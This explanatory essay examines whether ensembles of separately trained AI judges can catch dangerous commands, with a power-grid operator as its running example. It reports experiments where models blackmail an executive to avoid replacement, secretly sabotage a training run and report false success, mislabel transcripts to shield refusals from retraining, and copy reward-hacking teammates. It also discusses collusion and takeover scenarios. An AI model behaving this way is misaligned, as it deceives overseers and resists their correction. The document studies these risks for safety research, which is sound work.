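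Correlation accounts for only about half of the joint errors at these error rates, but it would account for nearly all of them at the much lower rates a safety target requires. The same drop in correlation would then prevent more than a quarter of joint failures. That would help, but it is a small reduction for a company that needs joint failures to be thousands of times rarer.

Adding a weaker model for the sake of variety can make the combination worse. Chen formed every possible trio from 15 models and compared each trio's majority vote with its best member. On average, voting reduced accuracy by 10 percentage points on the harder test and by 2 on the easier ones, because two weak models could outvote a strong one. Under a unanimity rule, a weak judge can't outvote a strong one, but it can still be a worse partner than a second good judge, as in the Littlewood–Miller model. Suppose a judge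 misses one bad command in 100. If a second judge is just as good and the correlation between their misses is 0.4, both miss 0.41% of bad commands. If the second judge instead misses one in ten, both miss 0.55%, even with a correlation of only 0.15. The weaker judge would probably also refuse more good commands.

Gottschalk and colleagues tried to make their networks differ by penalising a network during training for repeating the other's mistakes. A mild penalty gave the best result. It made the networks only slightly more different than they would otherwise have been, reducing the correlation to about 0.5, and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%. A severe penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but the average accuracy of the individual networks fell from 91% to 72%.

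For a developer of frontier systems, the main cost is pretraining. Coste and colleagues' ensemble was cheap because it required only fine-tuning. Pretraining three systems separately would cost about three times as much as pretraining one, unless the developer made each of them smaller. Splitting a fixed budget between two systems could still make sense under a unanimity rule. If failures are rare, the probability that both systems fail together is about ρp, the correlation between their failures times the failure rate of each. At a correlation of 0.4, each smaller system could therefore fail up to 2.5 times as often as the single large one before the pair became less safe. At 0.7, which is more plausible if the two share their data and training method, each could fail only about 1.4 times as often. None of these studies measured how much reliability a frontier system would lose if its developer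 halved the training budget.

A buyer can get variety much more cheaply, because other companies have already paid for the training. If the grid company's three judges cost about the same to run, it pays roughly three times as much per command as it would for one judge. Chen estimated the benefit of using different models by comparing votes among three models of similar accuracy with votes among three samples of the best one. The different models were right 2.7 percentage points more often on average, though in mathematics the advantage was smaller and not statistically significant.

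To choose its judges well, the company would have to measure how often they fail together on its own commands, for which it has no answer key. Gorbett and colleagues suggest a partial check, which is to ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. In their experiments, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the check could prove that at least 11% were. The check cannot detect an error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. If two models have been trained to answer such pairs consistently, they rarely contradict themselves, so the check would miss most of the errors they share.

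## Whether separately trained systems would share misaligned aims

Researchers can learn little about a model's aims from exam results, because a misaligned model could give the expected answers. They therefore rely on arguments about how companies build AI systems and on experiments that give models an opportunity and a reason to misbehave.

### The argument that all systems will be misaligned or none

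Some alignment researchers expect the leading AI systems of any period to be either all aligned or all misaligned, for three reasons. First, training an advanced system costs far more than running it, so its developer will use copies of it for nearly everything, and most other organisations will rent it instead of training their own. Second, the few developers who do compete will copy whatever worked for the first, because a failed training run is too expensive to risk. Third, developers will use their current systems to help build the next ones, which will probably turn out about as well aligned as the systems that helped. Less cautious developers may enter the field once training becomes cheap, but by then their systems will be too far behind the best to matter much.

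Shared training data and shared blind spots in safety testing can make systems make the same mistakes, and could also leave them with the same misaligned aims.

The premise about copies matters least for an ensemble, because its designer can insist on separately trained systems. Imitation between companies is harder to avoid. Three companies that follow the same recipe have in effect used one training method, and in the earlier calculation, adding runs of one doubtful method reduced the risk only slowly.

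Critics reply that developers may all use the same algorithms but fine-tune their systems on different data for different jobs, and that a system's aims may depend mostly on the fine-tuning. Defenders of the argument answer that a sufficiently general system can already do all these jobs, so fine-tuning only selects which job it does and leaves its aims unchanged.

One experimental result counts against that answer. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a language model on nothing but insecure code made it behave badly in many unrelated areas, as Dung and Mai (2025) recount in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. This suggests that a small amount of narrow training could give two systems built on the same base model different dispositions. But it also means that one careless fine-tuning step, repeated by several companies, could damage all their systems in the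 same way.

Critics also suggest that a second developer might skimp on safety to save money, which would produce a mixture of aligned and misaligned systems. Defenders think copying the first developer's safety methods would be the easiest and least risky choice. That seems plausible when the methods are cheap and make the product more useful, but less so when they are expensive or make a system less capable.

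Research on neural networks also gives a technical reason to expect similarity. As networks grow well past the size they need to fit their training data, those from different training runs tend to make more similar predictions. Networks also seem to favour simple solutions whatever the details of training. But this research measured predictions on ordinary test data, and a small remaining difference between two networks could still make one benign and the other malign.

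### The same degree of misalignment without the same aims

Even if every system in an ensemble were malign, they would still veto one another's schemes if their aims were unrelated. Nearly all of that protection would disappear if they shared an aim.

Defenders of the argument give several reasons to expect shared aims. Exact copies will have the same aims, and fine-tuning will mostly preserve whatever aims a base model already has. A misaligned system that helps build its successor can steer it towards the same aims. Even without any of this, a training process tends to favour certain substitutes for the intended goal, usually ones that are simpler to represent or quicker to compute, so two separate runs may arrive at the same substitute.

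Other researchers expect failed training to produce more or less random aims. The two sides disagree about how strongly a training process favours particular wrong goals, and nobody has measured this for advanced systems. An intermediate position seems most reasonable. Training that rewards a system for getting its commands approved makes approval itself an obvious substitute goal in every run. A more obscure goal that the training neither rewarded nor discouraged is less likely to appear in more than one run.

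Identical systems can also have conflicting aims if each one's aims are about itself. Suppose two copies of a system each have the goal of keeping themselves running. The same sentence describes both goals, but one copy's survival doesn't further the other's goal, so they would come into conflict if only one could survive. Being built alike doesn't ensure that people cooperate either.

### Systems aligned by different techniques

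If the main worry is a shared training method, a developer could align each system with a different technique. Dung and Mai analysed how much protection this variety might give in a paper whose final version appeared in July 2026. They mainly considered several techniques applied to the same system, but their analysis also applies to an ensemble. Under a unanimity rule, the ensemble is most vulnerable to conditions that could make every technique fail at once.

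The comparison covers seven techniques. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on feedback from people, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) on feedback from another AI, and weak-to-strong generalisation on feedback from a weaker supervisor. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into parts that weaker AIs can do, and a new system learns from the combined result. Representation engineering finds and adjusts the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals.

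For each technique, Dung and Mai ask whether each of seven conditions could make it fail. The table gives their answers, with "unclear" where they are undecided or where their text conflicts with their own table.

| Technique | Too costly for developers to adopt | Very high or suddenly rising capability | Deception early in training | Collusion between AIs | Broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning | Checking work as hard as doing it | Dangerous generalisation from training |
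|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |

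The three feedback techniques, which are also the easiest to adopt, share five weaknesses. An ensemble of one RLHF, one RLAIF and one weak-to-strong system would therefore be much less diverse than it sounds. For example, if training tends to produce deceptive systems early on, all three could pretend to be aligned.

Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, dangerous generalisation, and Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. Representation engineering and Scientist AI share no definite weakness. Scientist AI's clearest weakness is its high cost, which would no longer matter to someone who already had a working system. But nobody has yet built a Scientist AI that rivals ordinary models, so this pair is only a theoretical option.

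An assessor can't get the correlation they need from the table. It is based on reasoning rather than experiments, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. A "yes" means that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under a condition, so two systems with the same weakness won't necessarily both fail. The conditions are also probably not equally likely. If early deception were by far the most likely danger, pairing RLHF with representation engineering would help little, even though representation engineering avoids three of RLHF's other weaknesses.

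### Several developers' models in one scenario

The most direct evidence comes from testing models by different developers in the same scenario. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), 16 models each played an email assistant at a fictional company. The assistant had instructions to serve American interests. It learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon with a system that had different goals. The researchers wrote the scenario so that blackmail seemed the only way for the assistant to protect its goal.

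Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of 100 runs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95% and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B did so in 9% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in none, though a small change to the prompt raised Llama's rate to 12%. Anthropic had adjusted the prompts to provoke two of its own models, but they also provoked most of the others. In a second scenario, where the models could leak military blueprints to a rival firm, all 16 did so, at rates from 4% to 100%.

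In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the blackmail scenario is a very hard input. Suppose an ensemble of Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 meets such a situation once in 1,000 tasks, and its members never misbehave otherwise. All three would choose blackmail in about 73% of those situations (0.96 × 0.95 × 0.80), so they would fail together about once in 1,400 tasks. That is a million times the rate of one in 1.4 billion obtained by multiplying their overall misbehaviour rates, each slightly under one in 1,000. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Qwen3-235B would cut the joint failure rate to about one in 12,000.

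These figures depend on the assumption that a model willing to blackmail someone for its own sake would also approve another model's blackmail, which the experiment didn't test. The instruction to serve American interests gave all the models a common goal. When Anthropic removed that goal and left only the threat of replacement, Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs, but GPT-4.1 never did. A model that wants to avoid its own replacement has no obvious reason to help prevent another model's replacement. The study is good evidence that models from different developers can misbehave in the same situation, but weaker evidence that they share aims.

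It also supports the worry about shared tests. When the prompt told Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether the situation was a test, the model resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested. If other developers' models also behave better when they suspect a test, passing the same tests would be weak evidence of how any of them behaves outside tests.

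Newer models differ more from one another. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put each of twelve models in charge of a training run at a fictional AI laboratory. The training would remove another model's ability to report on its own internal states, and the model in charge had already objected to it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 trials and hid the interference in 11 of them. In one, it replaced the crucial data with zeros and reported success. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did so in 200 trials.

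Open interference was much more common than secret interference. Claude Opus 4.6 held up or altered the work without permission but told the team in 13 of 20 runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 7. So models from several developers seem to have had the same objection, but almost all the secret interference came from one model. An ensemble would have helped against secret changes if the other members had refused to approve them. It might have offered much less protection against changes that several members favoured.

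Lynch and colleagues also tested models as judges, which is closer to the grid company's arrangement. The judges read 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and labelled whether it had complied with its operator. The correct label was always "non-compliant", but the researchers told the judges in the prompt that their developer would use transcripts with this label to train future models not to behave that way. Five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of cases, and some wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to protect the refusals. Models from four other developers were wrong in 1% to 14% of cases.

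When the prompt instead said that the label "compliant" would discourage refusals, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%. The transcripts and correct answers were the same, so the model's errors depended on what it expected its label to do, which is much better evidence of an aim than a wrong exam answer.

If errors were independent, three of the Claude judges (Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6) would all give the wrong label about 52% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Choosing judges from different developers could therefore help far more against this kind of bias than it did against mistakes on exams. But Lynch and colleagues picked transcripts about AI welfare and mass surveillance, on which Claude models hold strong views, and didn't search as hard for subjects that would bias the other models. All three judges might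 be biased on a subject where their developers had instilled the same values.

These results count against the strict claim that all systems of a period will be aligned or misaligned together, but they don't refute it for the more advanced systems its defenders have in mind. They also don't show that models are becoming more diverse, because the 2025 and 2026 studies used different scenarios, and Lynch and colleagues adjusted their scenarios to provoke particular models. Developers can also change such behaviour. According to Lynch and colleagues, Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests since 2025.

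### Traits that pass from one model to another

Models can acquire one another's dispositions through training data, sometimes without any sign that a reader of the data would notice. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a liking for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour passed between models in the same way, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with sinister associations.

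This hidden transfer worked when both models began as copies of the same base model, or of closely related ones, and largely failed when they had different origins. Cloud and colleagues also proved a mathematical result that helps explain this. If two networks start from the same parameters, a small enough training step that makes one imitate the other's outputs will also move its parameters toward the other's, or at least not away from them, whatever the outputs are about.

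This is a strong reason to build an ensemble from systems with separate pretraining. Three systems fine-tuned from one base model could share a hidden trait if two of them had learned from the third's outputs, even if a person had checked every line of the data. Separate pretraining does not prevent this when the trait is visible in the text, because a model trained on another's written arguments for deceiving its operators can learn from the arguments themselves.

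Biased labels could also spread an aim. If a developer used one of the Claude judges from the labelling experiment to sort its training data, the judge's wrong labels would protect the refusals it approved of, and the next model would be more likely to refuse in the same way. The new model wouldn't need to share a starting point with the judge. If several developers used the same outside model to grade their training data, their systems might all pick up some of its preferences. This is a concrete example of the premise that current systems will shape their successors, but no one has yet shown it happening across several companies.

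### Whether the systems would collude

AI systems collude when they coordinate against the purpose for which someone combined them. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Eric Drexler argues that designers can readily prevent collusion, even among systems far more capable than people. Collusion is easiest, he says, when the systems are few, have similar histories and objectives, communicate freely, interact repeatedly, can see what the others do, and can carry out their scheme despite a few defections.

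Designers can reverse each of these conditions. They can use many different systems, assign some to criticise the others, and restrict communication between them. They can also use fixed models that treat each question as a separate decision, with no memory of earlier ones. Drexler points out that most of these choices are attractive anyway, because competing proposals and independent critics improve answers.

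The grid company already meets some of Drexler's conditions. Under its unanimity rule, one honest judge can defeat a scheme. The company can also wipe the judges' memories between commands and keep each judge from seeing the others' verdicts. But it has only three judges, and if they are all general-purpose language models with the same instructions, they are not very diverse in Drexler's sense.

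The standard reply is that very capable systems would cooperate if they could all do better that way, whatever obstacles people put between them. They might not need to communicate, because each could predict how the others would reason and join a scheme if it expected enough of them to join too. People couldn't take part because they can't predict the systems' reasoning well enough.

Systems with different aims might still cooperate to seize control. Suppose two systems each value control of the world's resources at 1, and value both the other's control and being switched off at 0. If they seize control together and toss a coin for it, each expects 0.5, which is better than being switched off. They would be indifferent only if their interests were exactly opposed, so that each valued the other's control at −1 and the coin toss was worth 0. Some supporters of Drexler's approach have suggested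 training systems with exactly opposite goals. Critics answer that current training methods don't let developers set a system's goals with anything near that precision.

Defenders of the approach say the reply assumes the systems are agents with far-reaching goals, whereas Drexler proposes systems that perform limited tasks. They also think that a general remark about clever agents is too weak a reason to dismiss a promising method. At least one prominent critic concedes that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but doubts that they could protect the world from stronger ones. The grid company only needs its judges to recognise dangerous commands, so Drexler's case is stronger for this use than for controlling a system far more capable than people.

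Experiments on today's models suggest that models may protect each other simply because they have similar values, without any secret bargain. When the Claude judges mislabelled refusals, they had made no agreement with the model they protected, but they approved of what it had done. Blocking communication can't prevent this unplanned cooperation, but using judges with different values can, so diversity is the most important of Drexler's conditions for an ensemble of present-day models.

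### Whether accident statistics apply

The formulas for redundancy came from the study of accidents, and applying them to AI systems that might be malign is controversial. In his 2022 essay *Godzilla Strategies*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth compares using one AI to oversee another to asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from a larger monster. He argues that people want an AI overseer because they can't detect the problems themselves, so if the overseer fails, nobody will notice in time to recover.

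One commenter replied that engineers routinely build reliable machines from unreliable parts. Data storage works well even though disks fail all the time, because designers know the failure rate and how many failures the system can tolerate. The commenter also proposed limiting the overseer's output to a choice between shutting the other system down and leaving it running. Such an overseer can do little damage itself, so adding it should reduce the risk unless it makes people reckless.

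Wentworth replied that error correction in storage rests on a precise, well-tested theory, and that alignment has no comparable theory. Wentworth thought training many opaque detectors would not fix this, because a change in how the overseen system thinks could defeat them all at once. A weaker version of the commenter's proposal still holds. Detectors that usually fail together are no worse than one detector, provided that they can only block actions, but multiplying their failure rates would understate the chance that they all fail.

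Other participants in the debate objected that the standard calculations assume failures happen at random. A 32-bit checksum, a short number computed from a file to reveal damage, misses only about one random corruption in four billion. But someone who alters the file deliberately can compute a new checksum to match, so the check will always miss the change. Protecting against deliberate changes requires a different tool, such as a digital signature. On this view, controlling a malign AI is a problem of security rather than reliability, because such a system can choose when to fail.

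Both sides are partly right. Accident statistics can help a developer estimate the chance that several training runs all produce malign systems, if the developer allows for causes the runs share, but they are almost useless for predicting what a malign system will do at a moment it chooses.

### Systems that become dependent in use

Systems that were independent when their training ended can influence one another once they work together. They may read the same instructions, see one another's answers or learn which behaviour gets rewarded. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured this influence in 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents.

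The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An honest agent could report the fault or submit a correct solution that would fail that test. A cheating agent broke its instructions by writing code to pass the faulty test. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a file listing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether it had been accepted.

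In the first round, 33% of the team agents cheated. The file was still empty, so they couldn't have been copying anyone. Vaid traced the increase to a single sentence in the teams' instructions, which stated that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. A sentence in a shared prompt can thus act as a common cause, and it would affect separately trained systems too if they all responded to it in the same way.

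Examples of cheating had an even stronger effect. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheating had been accepted. Showing them that the cheating had been rejected did little to prevent this, and agents that had started cheating continued to do so on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

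A rough calculation shows how much this could weaken an ensemble. If three agents each cheat 7% of the time and never see one another's work, all three will cheat on about 1 task in 2,900. If they instead work in turn, and the second and third each cheat 94% of the time after seeing the first one's cheating accepted, all three will cheat on about 1 task in 16, a rate 180 times as high. A judge that sees two approvals before giving its own verdict could be influenced in the same way, although cheating on a programming test is far from catastrophic and a judge reviewing one command is in a different position from a programmer on a team.

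The grid company can reduce this risk cheaply by hiding each judge's verdict from the others until all three have answered, having different people write each judge's instructions, and not retraining the judges on their joint decisions. But keeping systems apart can be hard. In August 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported that a large group of supposedly isolated AI agents had been communicating with one another.

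## Stopping or asking for help when systems disagree

Under a unanimity rule, one refusal blocks a command, but the rule doesn't specify what the grid company should do next. The company could drop the command and carry on, or it could treat the disagreement as a sign that one of the judges has gone wrong and stop until someone has investigated.

### The rule and its false alarms

Divergence-triggered shutdown is the more cautious policy. It halts the combined system, or hands the decision to people, whenever the individual systems' outputs differ by more than a set threshold. The designer has to decide what to compare, how large a difference to tolerate, and what to do when the outputs differ by more than that.

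If the judges give only yes-or-no verdicts, any split counts as divergence. If they estimate the chance that a command is safe, the rule can use the gap between the highest and lowest estimates. For estimates of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.60, the gap is 0.39, which exceeds a threshold of 0.2 but not one of 0.5. Three judges that all put the chance at 0.3 do not diverge, but they agree that the command is dangerous, so the company also needs an ordinary approval rule. Comparing whole plans or documents is harder because good systems often word the same thing differently. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between ordinary language models may shrink exponentially as outputs get longer.

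When the judges disagree, the company can switch the agent off, hand over to a simpler controller, or hold the disputed command and ask an engineer. Any of these does little harm if the decision can wait, as most routine switching can. But a car in fast traffic may cause a crash if it stops in its lane. It needs a fallback such as pulling over, which is itself a driving task, and the systems that have just disagreed are a poor choice to perform it. Refusing to act is also dangerous in a grid emergency. If a line is overloaded, somebody may have only a few minutes to move the load before other lines fail too. The company could let its existing automatic protection handle such cases without asking the judges.

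False alarms are the main drawback in daily use. Suppose the judges are all benign and disagree on 1% of 1,000 daily commands, causing ten stops a day. If each stop halts the agent for an hour, the agent is out of action for up to ten hours a day. If the company holds only the disputed commands, and an engineer needs 15 minutes to review each one, the reviews take two and a half hours a day. If one command in a million would be catastrophic, the engineer would see about 10,000 false alarms for every real one, which would come less than once every two years. The engineer might then override the real one out of habit.

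A shutdown rule also needs something that can enforce it. In the grid company's arrangement, ordinary software withholds the command, so no judge has to overpower another. *"Redundant" AI alignment* instead models AI systems that shut one another down. In one version of the model, an AI that goes out of control escapes shutdown only if it is more capable than all the others. The probability of catastrophe is then the probability that the most capable AI goes out of control, however many others there are. If more capable AIs are more likely to go out of control, adding systems raises the probability of catastrophe, because the most capable AI in a larger group tends to be more capable than the one in a smaller group.

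### When the systems agree on a mistake

A divergence rule does nothing when every system makes the same mistake. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, study this problem in medical question-answering systems that accept an answer when repeated samples agree on it. On some questions every sample gives the same wrong answer, so agreement does not show that the answer is right. They suggest examining how the samples came to agree, because the final answers look identical whether evidence settled an earlier dispute or all the samples had the same misconception from the start. Their method, ProbeGuard, uses the system's log to distinguish these cases, for instance by tracing how long a minority of samples kept disagreeing.

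The grid company would have no such log if its judges answered separately. Letting them discuss each command would create one, but it would also let them influence one another, and Vaid's experiments on cheating showed that this influence can be strong.

Even when judges agree, their confidence may indicate that they are wrong. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), language models debated exam questions, and in 586 cases they all agreed on a wrong answer by the third round. A rule that acts only when a single answer remains plausible would have held back 81.9% of these cases, but also 31.9% of the cases in which the models agreed on the right answer. Simply requiring the top answer to have a probability of at least 95% did nearly as well, holding back 79.4% and 26.8% respectively.

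At the first rule's error rate, the grid company would send about 320 sound commands a day to its engineers, compared with ten in the earlier example. That may be acceptable for a few very dangerous types of command. The rule would help only with honest mistakes, because a malign system could report complete confidence.

### The consensus algorithm

In the learning theory paper *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) study learners that must not give a wrong answer but may say "I don't know" a limited number of times. One of their algorithms starts with a list of every rule that might be correct. It answers when all the rules on the list agree. Otherwise it says "I don't know", receives the right answer and deletes the rules that got it wrong.

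Each admission of ignorance deletes at least one rule, so a learner with a list of H rules makes at most H − 1 admissions. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. The owner needs at most 89 admissions to learn to predict fights, even though 1,024 groups of regulars could turn up.

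However, a learner that must never be wrong can have to say "I don't know" very often. Suppose a command is safe only if certain conditions all hold, and a learner has to discover which of 40 possible conditions matter. A learner that is allowed to guess will make at most 41 mistakes, but one that must never guess wrong could have to say "I don't know" on the order of a million times, according to Li and colleagues' bound.

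In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski describes the consensus algorithm, which applies this method to models that might be malign. The models could be the 100 most probable hypotheses of an ideal statistical learner instead of the results of 100 training runs. When they disagree, the system asks for feedback, and the developer removes the models that the feedback proved wrong and may add replacements. Demski does not specify how closely the models must agree, for instance whether they need only favour the same option or must also give it similar probabilities.

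One benign model is enough to keep malign models from controlling the output, provided that it is always at least as accurate as they are. The malign models can then only agree with it or block the output. The benign model must be accurate because it may be removed if it makes a mistake, and the remaining models could all be malign.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues proved a version of this argument for a learner that imitates a human demonstrator. Earlier proofs about imitation assumed that the world restarts after each attempt. Cohen and colleagues dropped that assumption, so their results cover irreversible mistakes.

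The learner starts with many models of how the demonstrator might behave and gives each a prior weight, the probability that it is the true one. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the learner updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so models that gave the action a high probability gain weight. It then ranks the models by weight and selects each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. The designer chooses α, and a smaller value lets the learner select more models.

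The learner gives each action the lowest probability that any listed model gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act instead. The table below gives an invented example in which three models predict what a grid operator will do.

| | Wait | Reroute power | Disconnect a town | Ask the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | – |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | – |
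| Model C | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | – |
| Learner | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.31 |

Model C, which might be malign, assigns a 30% probability to the operator disconnecting the town. The learner never disconnects the town on its own, because model B assigns that action zero probability. As the operator's answers make the listed models agree more closely, the minimum probabilities add up to nearly one and the learner asks for help less often.

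As long as the true model is on the list, the learner is never more likely to take an action on its own than the demonstrator would be. But the demonstrator may also take the action when the learner asks for help, which adds to the total probability. Suppose an operator disconnects a town in 1% of such situations, and the learner does so on its own with probability 0.8% and asks half the time. The total probability is then 0.8% + 0.5 × 1% = 1.3%, slightly more than if the operator had been in charge throughout. These increases can add up over a long run, so the proof also requires showing that questions become rarer. The main theorem is that an event that would have been sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in charge the whole time is also unlikely with the learner.

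The theorem makes three assumptions. One of the learner's models must match the demonstrator exactly, which researchers call realizability. The setting must be fair, meaning that the world and the demonstrator behave the same way whether the learner or the demonstrator chose the earlier actions. And α must be far below the true model's prior weight, w. The chance that the true model ever drops off the list is at most α/w, so if α is a thousandth of w, the true model stays on the list permanently with a probability of at least 99.9%.

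Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. Each client wants a particular mix of features, such as vegetarian options or a Michelin star, and quits if the recommendations clearly depart from it. The learner has about half a million models of the agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. A client needs a recommendation on about three-eighths of the steps, so the learner asked for help with about 4% of the recommendations.

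The proven guarantees are far weaker than this. One theorem bounds the sum of the cubes of the learner's probabilities of asking. If all the models start with equal weight, the bound for the travel agent is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the sum over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768. The main theorem is informative only for events so unlikely under the demonstrator that writing out the odds would take more than ten billion billion digits. Cohen and colleagues say it is a weakness that their bounds depend on the true model's weight in this way, and they don't know whether a better rate is possible. The proof is a reason to think the approach is sound in principle, but a company could not use it to calculate whether it had met a target.

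### How many questions the learner must ask

In February 2021 Michael Cohen presented this work in a post called *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, and Paul Christiano responded with a difficult case. Suppose there are N models, only one of which is correct, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, all the bad models recommend the same catastrophic action and only the correct model disagrees. On every other decision, one bad model disagrees and the rest give the right answer. The split is always N − 1 to one, and the learner cannot tell whether the model that disagrees is the correct one, so it has to ask for help every time.

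If the models have equal weight, the number of questions in this example is one divided by the prior probability of the correct model. For a model of a human, Christiano puts that probability below 2 to the power of minus 100 trillion, so the number of questions would exceed 2 to the power of 100 trillion.

Cohen agrees that the example is valid but doesn't expect the real world to look like it at first, because most wrong models simply predict badly. If the learner's first observation were a paragraph of text, Cohen would expect at least half of the models that outrank the true one to have predicted something else. As long as each question eliminates such a large share, the number of questions grows only logarithmically with the number of models. The difficulty comes later, when the remaining wrong models can all predict the demonstrator correctly and err only on purpose. The important quantity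 is then the ratio of the malign models' weight to the correct model's weight.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a method that makes this precise for the simplest case, where there are two possible actions and every model predicts one with certainty. Kosoy assumes that the malign models have a total weight of at most ε and that the correct model has a weight of at least δ. The learner discards any model with a weight below δ, then adds up the weight behind each action. If one action leads by more than ε, the learner takes it, because the malign models cannot have produced a lead that large. It also acts if all the remaining models agree, and otherwise it asks for help.

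Each early question removes about half of the remaining weight, since the learner asks only when the two sides are nearly equal. After about log(1/ε) questions, the remaining weight is of the same order as ε. Each later question removes at least one model of weight δ or more, so at most about ε/δ questions remain. If the malign models have a total weight of 1 in 1,000 and the correct model has 1 in a million, the learner asks roughly ten questions in the first phase and on the order of 1,000 in the second.

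Christiano accepts this bound for people whose behaviour is completely predictable. For people who act partly at random, he expects the number of questions to grow with the square of the ratio, so a thousand questions would become a million. This is because malign models can then shift the probabilities slightly instead of making outright errors. Kosoy also points out a gap in the argument for safety. A series of actions could be dangerous even if a harmless model recommended each one, because the recommendations may come from different models.

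Cohen and Christiano disagree most about how large the ratio is. In their setting, each extra bit needed to describe a model halves its prior weight. Christiano finds it plausible that an honest model with a trillion-bit description would need 100 bits more than the simplest effective malign one. That would make the ratio about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, and require far too many questions to be practical. Cohen expects the honest model to be simpler, because a malign model has to compute both the right answer and when to depart from it. Christiano answers that the malign model could still be shorter, because a short program that derives a model of a human by reasoning may take fewer bits to write down than the model of the human itself.

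Cohen and Christiano also disagree about when malign models would strike. Cohen thinks many would choose the same few important moments, so one question would expose them all. In his view, spreading out their attacks would use up the overseers' patience, but the benefit would go to other malign models. Christiano replies that once overseers are sure to check the best moments, malign models do better to choose a quieter one. He argues that if there are a billion competent malign models and people can answer only a billion questions, the damage will be at least as great as the billionth-best opportunity allows.

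Nobody can measure the disputed weights, but the dispute matters less for an ensemble of separately trained systems than for Cohen's learner, because the ensemble contains far fewer models. If 100 systems always predict with certainty, and one of them is benign and never wrong, 99 questions are enough to eliminate every system that ever errs. However, the developer might not have a system among the 100 that is both benign and never wrong.

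A more general result limits how rarely any learner can safely ask for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) assumes that a mentor can always show the learner what to do, and that an action the mentor chose in a similar situation is probably safe in this one. Even so, in the worst case a learner must either keep asking at a steady rate forever or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy is of a kind that can be learned when mistakes are harmless, the paper gives an algorithm that asks at a rate falling towards zero, while its total chance of catastrophe over the whole run approaches the mentor's own. The grid company could hope for this if its engineers follow regular principles, but not if each emergency calls for a fresh judgement.

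### Demski's objections and Cohen's replies

Demski considers the extra computing the least of the consensus algorithm's problems. Running 100 models takes about 100 times as much computing as running one, and an ensemble may need to be larger still if benign models are rare. Cohen replied that any learner has to evaluate many candidates before it finds a good one, so keeping the runners-up takes little extra computing. That is true of an ideal statistical learner, but Demski pointed out that neural network training improves a single candidate step by step and leaves no runners-up. Earlier snapshots from the same run would be worse versions of much the same model.

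Separate training runs could supply the other candidates, but Demski doubts that their chances of being safe are independent, for the reasons given in the section on correlation. Cohen doubts that retraining a large model a huge number of times would help much, and doesn't advocate it. Cohen argues that a generally intelligent system must be able to generate diverse hypotheses, so one network may already contain them. Demski asked how anyone would check whether hypotheses inside a network agree. Cohen considers this an open research problem that may be tractable, while Demski reports that other researchers spent a long time on the consensus algorithm and concluded that it led nowhere. Demski's case is stronger for present-day neural networks, because a company has no way to separate the hypotheses inside one and so can't hold a vote among them.

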